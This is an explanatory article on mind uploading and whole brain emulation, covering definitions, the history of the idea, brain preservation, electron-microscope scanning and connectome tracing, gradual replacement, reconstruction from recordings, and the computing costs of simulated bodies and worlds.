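# Mind uploading and mind transfer: what they mean, how they might happen, and how much computing they would take

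## What do "mind uploading" and "mind transfer" mean?

Mind uploading is the idea of copying or moving a particular person's mind from the brain into a computer. Mind transfer is the wider idea of moving a mind into any new carrier, whether a computer, a robotic body or another biological body. Nobody has done either. Both ideas are familiar from science fiction, and philosophers use them as thought experiments about consciousness and identity. Since the late 1980s, a small number of scientists and engineers have also treated mind uploading as a technical problem, mostly under the name of whole brain emulation. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail.

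Published estimates of the computing power such a model would need range from about 10^12 to about 10^43 operations per second. Much of this range comes from disagreement about what the model has to reproduce, so the definitions matter more here than they would in a settled field.

### Neurons, connectomes and computing speed

A neuron is a nerve cell. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels along a fibre called the axon to synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strength. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how the brain stores memories. An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses,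 or very roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron.

A brain's connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which, much like a machine's wiring diagram. A working model of the brain also needs to include how strong each connection is, how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and how all of this changes over time.

The usual measure of computing speed is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One operation is a basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Estimates for brain models normally assume that the model runs in real time, meaning that one second of brain activity takes one second to simulate. A machine with a tenth of the necessary speed could still run the model if it had enough memory, but it would take ten seconds to simulate each second of activity.

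### What the terms cover

The standard technical description of mind uploading comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a "roadmap" that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford University. The plan is to scan the structure of one brain in detail and use the scan to build software that, on a suitable machine, behaves much as the original brain did.

Uploading differs from emulation, although many writers treat them as the same. A whole brain emulation of a mouse, or of a generic human brain pieced together from several donors, would not upload anyone. Conversely, some proposals would move a mind by replacing brain tissue with artificial parts, piece by piece, while the person is alive. The noun "upload" means the mind or person that would be running after mind uploading.

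People use these terms loosely. Sandberg and Bostrom give "downloading" as another informal name for emulating a brain, but in fiction it often means moving a mind from a computer into a new body. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, uses "mind transfer" for the move from a brain to a computer, which makes it a synonym of mind uploading. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* entry covers copying or transferring a personality into software, while its *Identity Transfer* entry covers movement from one body to another, including brain transplants, possession by aliens and serial lives in cloned bodies. Body swaps have a separate entry. Mind transfer in the broad sense covers the upload stories and most of the others.

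### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another computer, so that software for an old machine can run on a new one. It tracks the contents of the old machine's memory and the steps by which the processor changes them, but not the currents in the transistors. An emulation reproduces the internal causal steps that lead to a system's outputs, while a simulation need only reproduce the outputs.

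Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system S have a state x(t) at time t, an input I and an output O(t), with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The function f turns the present state and input into the next state, and g gives the output for a state. A model T has its own state X(t) and functions F and G. T simulates S if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. T emulates S if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the states of the two systems. The internal dynamics are then identical, so the outputs cannot match merely because G was chosen to make them match.

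Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and each press flips a single switch inside, turning the lamp on or off. A second box keeps a list of every press, counts the list, and lights its lamp if the count is odd. Nobody could tell the boxes apart from outside. But the switch has two possible states and the list has indefinitely many, so their states can't be matched one to one, which means the second box simulates the first without emulating it.

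The strict definition fails for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. But the brain is also noisy, and its noise does not prevent coherent thought. They therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. An upload could then think different thoughts from the ones the biological person would have gone on to think, as long as that person could have had them.

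Emulation in this sense requires a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both are right, the higher-level behaviour should follow, even if nobody can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that some understanding is still needed to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

The hard part is recognising which data matter. Nobody knows whether the brain's state x(t) should contain only spikes and synaptic strengths, or also chemical concentrations, or individual molecules. The right level of description is obvious for a computer because engineers designed it around bits, but nobody designed the brain. Brain emulation depends on scale separation, the condition that one can predict larger-scale events without tracking everything at a smaller scale.

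*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce convincing new passages with the writer's style and opinions. It will probably fail in unfamiliar situations, because a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible one. According to the report, an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

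People also invent childhood memories in good faith, and a faithful emulation of such a person would be prone to the same inventions. The difference is that even a false memory in an emulation would arise from the same stored traces, and by the same process, as it does in the person.

### From a working brain to a particular person

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three kinds of emulation. A brain emulation models a brain's states and workings in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulation good enough to produce the effects of a mind, including experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind, and only this kind would be mind uploading in the full sense.

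They then list nine success criteria in ascending order. The first three are not yet emulations, because they don't involve running a model. A parts list (1a) is an inventory of all the objects in the brain at some size scale, with their properties and interactions. A complete scan (1b) is a high-resolution three-dimensional image of one brain. A brain database (2) combines the two by matching the objects in the scan to objects that a model can compute.

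Rung 3 is the functional brain emulation. The model runs and shows a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. Rung 4, the species-generic emulation, adds the species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn. A human model on this rung would behave like a human being, but not like any particular person. Rung 5 is the individual brain emulation. Its activity resembles that of one specific brain more than any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. For animals, the test is that a person who knew the animal should be able to recognise it.

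The ladder splits into three types of emulation above rung 5. A social role-fit emulation (6a) can take over a human role, for example by doing all the tasks of a job. At the extreme, friends of the original person could not tell from its answers whether they were dealing with the person or the emulation. A mind emulation (6b) has the kind of subjective experience the original brain would have had. A personal identity emulation (6c) is a continuation of the original person, so that the person could rationally look forward to its future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom also call 6a a "person emulation", which is imprecise because a system could meet 6a without having any experience.

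Observers could in principle check rungs 1 to 5 and 6a by measuring activity or watching behaviour, but no accepted measurement exists for 6b or 6c. Rung 6b assumes that the same mental state can occur in different materials, which is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Rung 6c is even harder to reach by engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even an exact material duplicate of a brain might fail it, and if so, better scanning would not settle the matter. They set 6a, 6b and 6c aside and concentrate on rungs 1 to 5, but anyone who hoped to survive by uploading would care mostly about 6b and 6c.

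### The minimal brain emulation

While the ladder ranks results, Zanichelli and colleagues add a standard for how a model must work inside. They call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it has the smallest set of properties that would make it an emulation rather than a simulation. A model can meet this standard and still be inaccurate, because they treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers measure by comparing a model's predictions with biological data.

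Their criteria draw on eleven scales. Four describe the model's output: how complex its behaviour is, how much personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. The other seven describe how the model is built, ranging from pure simulation to full emulation.

| Property | Simulation end | Intermediate step | Emulation end |
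|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | Statistical rules from biological studies or a partial connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Several subclasses of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity (change with experience) | None | Synapses that change with the timing of spikes | Full change, including growth and loss of connections |
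| Neuron model | Simple units without spikes | Spiking neurons, each treated as a single point | Compartment models, which divide each cell into many small electrical segments |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how neurons respond) | None | Several interacting systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Fine enough to follow spikes | Microseconds or faster |

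A model could therefore score well on every output and still fall short, because lifelike behaviour does not raise its score in the first row if its connections are invented. The phrase "whole brain" also needs care. Zanichelli and colleagues apply it to any model that includes at least 90 percent of the target brain's neurons. A model of a human brain could leave out more than eight billion neurons and still qualify. That threshold is reasonable as a convention for comparing studies, but it would do little to reassure a person hoping to be copied.

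### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom tentatively trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal told what he called a fable about a person whose body has worn out. Surgeons house the living brain in a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and join its nerves to optical instruments, microphones and mechanical limbs. The brain would still die after perhaps three hundred or a thousand years, so Bernal imagined connecting several brains into a compound mind, in which older members pass their memories into a common stock before dying. He considered replacing the brain cells themselves only towards the end. Exchanging a cell for "a synthetic apparatus", he wrote, "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". He gave no argument for this claim, and it remains in dispute.

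Bernal wrote before digital computers existed, but fiction writers soon imagined putting minds into them. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), as Sandberg and Bostrom recount, a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and repeatedly places them in new manufactured bodies. The protagonist of Frederik Pohl's 1969 story "The Schematic Man", an early example in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, encodes himself as a computer program.

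In 1971 George M. Martin, a scientist who studied the biology of ageing at the University of Washington, made a similar suggestion. He proposed that people could have their brains preserved at low temperature until later generations could read out the stored information into computers far more capable than neurons. He called the final step "pure science fiction" and said the plan rested on faith that science would keep growing and that humanity would not destroy itself first.

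The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized a detailed procedure for mind uploading in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a version he adapted from the book the following year, a robot surgeon models and removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, then connects the finished program to a new artificial body.

In the Xerox technical report *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle (1989) reviewed microscopes, stains and image-analysis software, and predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". He justified the work by its value to neuroscience, medicine and artificial intelligence, but Sandberg and Bostrom regard his report as the first careful analysis of brain emulation, because an emulation would need such a map. The forecast was optimistic. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had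 complete connectomes only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies, and the largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution of synapses was about one cubic millimetre. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Chatbots, implants and brain transplants

Some companies use the vocabulary of uploading for chatbots that users shape with their own journals and messages. The makers of one mobile app, Mind Upload, describe it as a way to upload one's consciousness. As in the diary example, these systems imitate a person's outputs without examining the person's brain.

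Collecting more data would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the proposal that a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does might be enough to build an emulation. A lifetime's recording would come to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among some 10^22 possible connections between neurons. Listing the neuron to which each synapse leads would take about 37 bits per synapse (enough to pick one neuron out of 10^11). That list would be nearly twenty times the size of the whole recording, even without the synaptic strengths. This is good evidence that a recording cannot determine the wiring of a brain. It is weaker evidence about personality, since nobody knows how much of the wiring matters to being a particular person. A rich enough recording might yield something that friends would accept as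 the person, as rung 6a requires, without being an emulation.

A brain implant leaves the mind in the brain. Electrode arrays pick up signals from hundreds to a few thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and some can also stimulate nearby tissue. The company Neuralink, which announced its first human patient in 2024, makes implants meant mainly to help people with paralysis. Some futurists imagine a person gradually extending the brain with outside software until the biological part no longer matters. This would not require a model of the original brain at any stage. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count it as brain emulation, and consider its feasibility too ill-defined to judge.

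A brain transplant moves a person without copying anything. If surgeons placed a living brain in a robotic body, as in Bernal's fable, the operation could be called mind transfer in the widest sense. It would not be uploading, because the same neurons would still be doing the thinking, and they would go on ageing. Moravec also found a transplant inadequate because it would remove most of the body's limits but leave the fixed intelligence of the human brain unchanged. He wrote that he wanted a way to get the mind out of the brain.

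## How might a mind be copied or moved out of a brain?

Writers on mind uploading have proposed four main routes: slicing and scanning a preserved brain to build a model (scan-and-copy), scanning a living brain without harming it, gradually replacing the brain with artificial parts, and reconstructing the person from diaries and recordings. Scan-and-copy gets most of the technical attention because neuroscientists already do its early steps on small pieces of brain.

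### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue begins to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply, so scan-and-copy has to start with preservation. Neuroscientists who map animal brains pump a fixative through the blood vessels, usually an aldehyde such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde. The fixative kills the cells but holds their structures in place by bonding neighbouring proteins together. Fixed tissue keeps well enough for a laboratory project, but it may not last the decades or centuries that a person waiting for an upload might need, because fats and some other molecules can still drift.

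Cold storage would stop the drift, but ice crystals tear cell membranes. Cryonics organisations, which store the bodies or heads of legally dead people in the hope of reviving them, therefore replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze. The antifreeze tends to dehydrate and shrink the brain, which makes its wiring hard to follow under a microscope. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids this by applying the fixative first. The fixed tissue tolerates a slow infusion of antifreeze, and technicians can then cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it solidifies like glass without forming ice.

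The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered a prize for keeping the connections in a large mammal's brain intact. A team from the company 21st Century Medicine won the $80,000 prize in 2018 by using this method on a pig's brain. The judges examined electron microscope images to see whether the connections could still be traced. These images don't directly show whether memories were preserved, and no test of memory exists for a fixed brain.

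Nectome, a start-up that grew out of the prize-winning work, proposed in 2018 to offer the procedure to people with terminal illnesses. Fixatives work best while blood is still reaching the tissue, so the company planned to connect each patient, under general anaesthesia, to a heart-lung machine and pump the chemicals in through the arteries of the neck. Nectome called the procedure "100 percent fatal" and hoped to offer it under California's assisted-dying law. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where one neuroscientist had worked with the company, ended the collaboration that year after other scientists criticised it.

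Preserving a brain is still a bet that the necessary technology will be invented. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey from *MIT Technology Review*, lists freezing brains in liquid nitrogen among the projects technologists are exploring.

### Slicing and imaging

The scan must be fine enough to follow the thinnest axons and show the smallest parts of synapses, which are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Sandberg and Bostrom infer that the images need a resolution of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions. They assume slices 50 nanometres thick, so each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, measures 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres contains 1.1 × 10^21 voxels of this size.

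In Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, a thousand automated lathes would shave the brain with diamond knives and collect the slices on tape. This would take about three and a half years if each lathe worked ten times as fast as the 2008 prototype. Electron microscopes would then scan the tape, because light microscopes cannot resolve enough detail. They suppose that only a tenth of the tissue needs the highest resolution. A thousand microscopes, each with a thousand electron beams reading a million voxels per second, could scan that tenth in under four years.

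Microscopes have not improved as quickly as Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 plan required. They thought a thousand-beam instrument was reachable within ten years, but the most advanced ones Zanichelli and colleagues describe have 91 beams. Including downtime and sample changes, each averages 100 to 200 million voxels per second, compared with the billion that the plan assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

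At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. One microscope running continuously would image between 3 × 10^16 and 6 × 10^16 voxels in ten years, so scanning the whole brain in that time would take roughly 20,000 to 40,000 microscopes. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so 30,000 would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion, excluding staff and maintenance.

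At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the size of the brain. A zettabyte is 10^21 bytes, and one forecast put the world's digital storage capacity in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe software that compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling later reconstruction. At 128-fold compression, the images of a human brain would fill about 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). The largest commercial data centres can already store several exabytes.

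Sandberg and Bostrom suggest avoiding most of the data storage by extracting the wiring during the scan and discarding the images. This would be risky with a unique brain, since mistakes couldn't be corrected later. Alternatively, they suggest keeping the brain slices and rescanning any part when necessary.

Researchers are still far from mapping a whole human brain at this level of detail. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of one cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 percent of a human brain. The tissue came from the temporal cortex of a woman undergoing surgery for epilepsy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them, but people had proofread only 104 of the cells in the first release.

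### Tracing the wiring

To turn a stack of images into a connectome, software has to align the slices and then decide which patches in neighbouring images belong to the same cell. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, which join different neurons together. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. The best alignment software misaligns about 0.06 percent of image pairs, which would mean about 30 misalignments along that millimetre. Not every misalignment breaks the trace, but some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower part of the spine and would cross many more of them.

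People correct the remaining errors by hand. In the human cortex sample, experts needed more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

Better software has already cut this figure. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 Wellcome Trust report put the cost of proofreading a mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the imaging. Schons, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, now thinks a full mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours.

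The second reason is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, up to about twenty times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve its synapses. The third is barcoding, in which viruses deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins. If a slice is lost or damaged, the software can match the pieces on either side by their markers. In a test on mouse tissue by the non-profit E11 Bio, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single-colour method.

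Only living neurons can make the barcode proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded brain would need gene therapy before death, which isn't a drawback in research on mice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. There would also be too few codes for each neuron to have its own. Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, give about 260,000 combinations, and even 25 would give only about 34 million, so the software would have to use position to tell apart neurons with the same code.

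Schons finds it plausible that readers of the essay will live to see the first human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. The mouse forecast that supports this view is untested. Even if it is right, a human connectome would cost around $240 billion at the same price per cubic millimetre, because a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain.

### Working out how each part behaves

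The next step is to turn the wiring diagram into a working model, which may be harder than the scan. Electron microscope images give only partial evidence of how strong each synapse is and how each cell responds. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's review, synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin layer appear to inhibit it. The size of the packets in which a neuron stores its chemical signals also narrows down which chemical it uses.

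Other properties leave no visible trace. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, which they need to respond normally. Stimulation can switch a silent synapse on, but in an electron microscope it looks the same as an active one. A model built from shape alone would therefore include connections that weren't working in the original brain. Shape may also fail to reveal how a neuron fires. For one common type of cortical cell, some studies have found that shape predicts the pattern of firing and others have not.

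Chemical labels could fill some of these gaps. In array tomography, technicians stain slices for certain proteins, photograph them, wash out the stain and repeat with another, then image the slices with an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy can also show proteins and wiring together. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method, LICONN, that identified exciting and inhibiting synapses in mouse cortex, along with gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes often miss. It covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours.

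Even with a complete list of molecules, researchers would need a rule for converting structure into behaviour. The natural way to find one is to record living neurons and then map the same ones after death. Researchers can do this in small animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. They propose learning the rule in worms, flies and fish, where the whole brain is accessible, and applying it to larger brains. Researchers can also test individual human cells by keeping alive slices of brain tissue that surgeons remove during some operations. No one yet knows whether rules learned from small animals and pieces of human cortex would be accurate enough for one particular person.

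The final step is to start the model. A fixed brain has no electrical activity, so the scan would lose whatever the person was thinking at the time and probably the last few minutes of experience. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very unlikely that an emulation would need this momentary state. Medical experience supports this view. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients can wake up with their long-term memories intact.

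### Scanning a living brain

A scan that left the brain unharmed would remove the need to die first. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that this seems impossible with any known form of imaging, partly because a living brain moves. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, and each breath by 300 to 950. Even the smallest of these movements is more than two thousand times the width of the thinnest axons. The tissue is stable for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds at a time, so the scanner would need to finish an image in that time or track the movement almost perfectly.

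The scanner would also need to image through about 150 millimetres of brain. Light scatters long before that depth, and the best laser microscopes reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. X-rays pass through easily, but a high-resolution image requires a high dose. A dose of 10^6 X-ray photons per square micrometre kills yeast cells, and X-ray microscopes with a resolution of 50 nanometres need more than that. Frozen tissue can tolerate a thousand times more radiation, but freezing the brain would rule out scanning it alive.

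Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is harmless and reaches the whole brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as the only candidate, even in principle, for scanning a living brain. It detects signals mainly from the hydrogen atoms in water. Each doubling of the resolution cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight, because each voxel then contains an eighth as much water. The water molecules also move during the measurement, which blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres.

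That limit isn't absolute. Researchers using tiny coils and very strong magnetic gradients have reached about 3.5 micrometres on small samples in a 30-hour scan. But this is still about seventy times too coarse to see the thinnest axons, and the best scanners for living people only resolve details about half a millimetre across. Freezing would stop both the water and the movement, so MRI might one day help map preserved brains.

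The remaining proposal is to record from inside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe placing 10^12 microscopic machines, or nanoprobes, in and around the neurons, about a dozen to each. The nanoprobes would have to record the activity of every neuron and send the data out of the skull without disturbing the thoughts they were recording. One design uses a network of fibres to carry 10^18 bits per second. The fibres would occupy 30 cubic centimetres, equal to about 41 percent of the volume of blood in the brain, and could obstruct blood flow if they ran through the vessels.

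Recording activity alone might not be enough either, because a memory that the person did not recall during the scan might not show up. The probes would then also need to trace the wiring by touch and sample the chemistry inside the cells. Nobody has built such a device, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that too little is known about how machines would interact with living tissue to judge whether it is possible.

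### Gradual replacement

Moravec's procedure is the best-known version of gradual replacement. The patient stays awake, with the skull open. A robot surgeon places a hand covered in tiny sensors on the surface of the brain, measures the outermost layer and writes a program that imitates it. The program runs alongside the living cells while the surgeon compares the two and corrects the program where they differ. Electrodes then let the program take over from the cells, and the patient can press a button to switch between them. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent and removes the idle tissue. The surgeon then moves the hand down to the next layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the program has replaced the whole brain.

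The procedure avoids some of the difficulties of scanning a living brain. The sensors only have to measure one thin layer at a time, and if the program is wrong, the surgeon finds out before removing the cells. Many people find it more reassuring than scan-and-copy because the patient never loses consciousness, though philosophers disagree about whether staying conscious would make any difference to survival.

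Replacing a living brain with a program in stages is harder to engineer than scanning a preserved brain. The tissue is still moving and changing while the surgeon measures it, and the program has to exchange signals with the remaining brain at every stage. If the boundary between the two ran down the middle of the brain, it would cut through the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million axons that joins the two halves. By comparison, Neuralink's current implant has 1,024 electrodes, and in one patient some of its threads pulled back out of position after surgery.

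Unlike a model built from a preserved brain, the program must also run in real time from the first layer onward, because it has to keep pace with the remaining living neurons. The button test could miss some faults. A patient might notice a missing patch of vision at once, but a fault in how the program learned or stored memories could take weeks to appear, and by then the original tissue would be gone.

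Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that gradual replacement is unlikely to come first. Anyone who could measure and replace living tissue at this scale could use the same equipment to take a brain apart and scan it, without keeping the patient alive. They add that people might eventually prefer replacement if non-destructive scanning proved impossible.

### Reconstructing a person from recordings

Reconstruction from recordings needs no brain surgery, and its main obstacle is a shortage of information. The earlier comparison between a lifetime's recording (under 2 × 10^14 bits) and a list of every synapse's destination is slightly unfair to the recording, because a list is not the most compact way to describe the wiring. A stricter calculation counts the ways to place 10^14 synapses among the 10^22 possible connections, with no more than one synapse in each. The number of bits needed to pick out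 one arrangement is

log₂ C(10^22, 10^14) ≈ 10^14 × log₂(e × 10^8) ≈ 2.8 × 10^15,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The wiring would take about fourteen times as many bits as the recording contains. Storing each synapse's strength on a scale of sixteen levels would add another 4 × 10^14 bits, which is twice the size of the recording on its own.

A better camera could record more bits than the wiring requires, but most of them would describe the rooms and streets around the person, and the useful part is how the person responded. The figure of 2 × 10^14 bits works out at about 80,000 bits per second over eighty years. High-definition video can easily use 5 million bits per second, so a lifetime of it would come to more than 10^16 bits, several times the figure for the wiring. But if someone's words and movements expressed 100 bits in every waking second, eighty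 years of them would amount to less than 2 × 10^11 bits, which is under a ten-thousandth of what the wiring requires.

Even the stricter calculation probably overstates how much a reconstruction would need, because human brains share much of their layout. If researchers understood that shared layout well enough, a recording would only have to supply what is particular to the person, though some of that may never show in behaviour.

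Some advocates, such as the futurist Martine Rothblatt, expect more from this route. In the 2014 book *Virtually Human*, Rothblatt argued for "mindclones", conscious software versions of people. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* lists them as available only "in unconscious formats". Sandberg and Bostrom see a more modest use for recordings in testing an emulation made by some other method. Engineers could put the emulation in situations from the person's past and check whether it behaved as the person had.

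## How does transfer into a computer differ from transfer into a robotic or other artificial body?

An upload in a robot would need the same brain model as an upload in a simulated world. Cameras and motors can replace eyes and muscles, but the model would still do the thinking, so a better robot would not make a brain easier to scan or model. The destination mainly affects where the model gets its sensory signals and how fast it has to run.

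Sandberg and Bostrom describe a complete system as several connected programs. A brain emulator computes the brain's activity and exchanges nerve signals with a body simulator, which turns muscle commands into movement and calculates what the body would feel. An environment simulator models the surroundings and how they respond. For an upload with a physical body, the real world replaces the environment simulator, and the body simulator does little more than translate between nerve signals and the hardware, which could be a robot or a living body with electronic connections to its nerves. The computer running the brain model could be inside the body or elsewhere.

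| Destination | What carries the mind | What supplies senses and movement | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a simulated body and world | A brain model in a data centre | Software models of a body and its surroundings | Operators can pause or delete the upload; a crude world may feel confining |
| Robot with the computer on board | A brain model inside the robot | Cameras, microphones, touch sensors and motors | A flat battery stops the mind; an accident can destroy mind and body together if there is no backup |
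| Robot steered by a distant computer | A brain model in a data centre | The same robot parts, over a radio or cable link | Delay makes movement clumsy; a broken link cuts off the senses |
| Biological or part-biological body | A living brain, or a brain model connected to the body's nerves | Living eyes, ears, skin and muscles | Nerves may not reconnect; the immune system may reject the graft; the body ages |

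The same upload could live in a simulated world and connect to a robot when it had something to do in the physical world.

A brain model could run briefly without a body. Over longer periods, Sandberg and Bostrom think a human emulation would need a body and some contact with others. They cite 1966 research suggesting that people kept without normal sensation or movement develop problems with thinking and perception within a few days. To test brain models, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend connecting them to simulated or robotic bodies and comparing their behaviour with the original animal's. Some researchers already do this with simulated flies, but Zanichelli and colleagues say it is not yet standard practice.

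### The cost of a simulated body and world

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between adequate and convincing simulations of a body and its environment. An adequate body gives the brain model enough of the right kind of information to function and act, while a convincing one feels almost or exactly like the original. An adequate environment gives the upload enough activity that researchers can evaluate it. In a convincing environment, the upload would find it hard or impossible to tell the simulation from reality.

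Adequate simulations of a body and its surroundings need little computing power. By 2008, a model of the human skeleton with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 independent ways of moving could run on an ordinary workstation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that video game software could already provide a good enough world, although it covers only sight and sound. They suspect that a person could adapt to such a world but would find it confining, so convincing environments might matter mostly for an upload's long-term mental health.

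For a realistic body, they estimate a cost of about 100 teraflops (a teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s). They start from a 2005 simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb. A processor running at a few billion operations per second took 240 seconds to compute each frame of movement. The whole body has about 600 muscles, or twenty times as many. Sandberg and Bostrom don't give a frame rate, but with a processor speed of 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s and 25 frames per second, the cost in real time would be

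3 × 10^9 × 240 × 20 × 25 = 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

or 360 teraflops. Their figure is therefore a rough order of magnitude.

A convincing virtual environment would need several hundred teraflops, most of it for vision. One estimate for lifelike images at 30 frames per second is 518 to 1,037 teraflops. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this too high, because the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its gaze and the program could draw everything else coarsely. Computing the sound waves in a two-metre cube takes up to 16 teraflops, though other methods need less. The sense of balance needs almost no computation. Touch needs little, but it must be updated often, perhaps a thousand times per second.

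Smell and taste are less well understood. Humans have about 350 working types of smell receptor, and nobody knows which molecules a simulated world would need to include. Eating would be particularly hard to imitate because it also depends on texture. But a convincing world doesn't have to be physically exact. In one experiment, people overlooked a 20 percent change in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and a 3 percent change when they were.

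A handful of today's high-end graphics processors could supply the several hundred teraflops needed to simulate a body and world. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a minuscule fraction of what the brain model would need. They estimate that a spiking model of the human brain would take 10^18 FLOP/s, so a body and world requiring 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s would add only 0.05 percent. However, if the lowest published estimates for the brain (about 10^12 FLOP/s) were correct, the body and world would need 500 times as much computing as the brain.

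### Keeping up with the physical world

In a simulated world, the brain model doesn't have to run in real time. If the computer can run it at only a tenth of that speed, engineers can slow the world by the same factor and the upload won't notice. Simulating the world also takes less computing power, because the computer has ten times as long to work out each second of it. The upload would have trouble only when dealing with people outside. A conversation that felt like an hour to the upload would take them ten hours.

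An upload controlling a robot has to keep up with the physical world, whereas a simulated world can be slowed to match the upload. A cup that falls from a height of one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land. An upload running at a tenth of normal speed would experience this as 0.045 seconds, while people need about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. It would have too little time to catch the cup, and it would probably fall over whenever it tripped. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slowly if computing power is scarce, although elsewhere in their roadmap they think that even early ones will probably run close to real time. If early emulations are slow, the first uploads could live in simulated worlds but not in robots.

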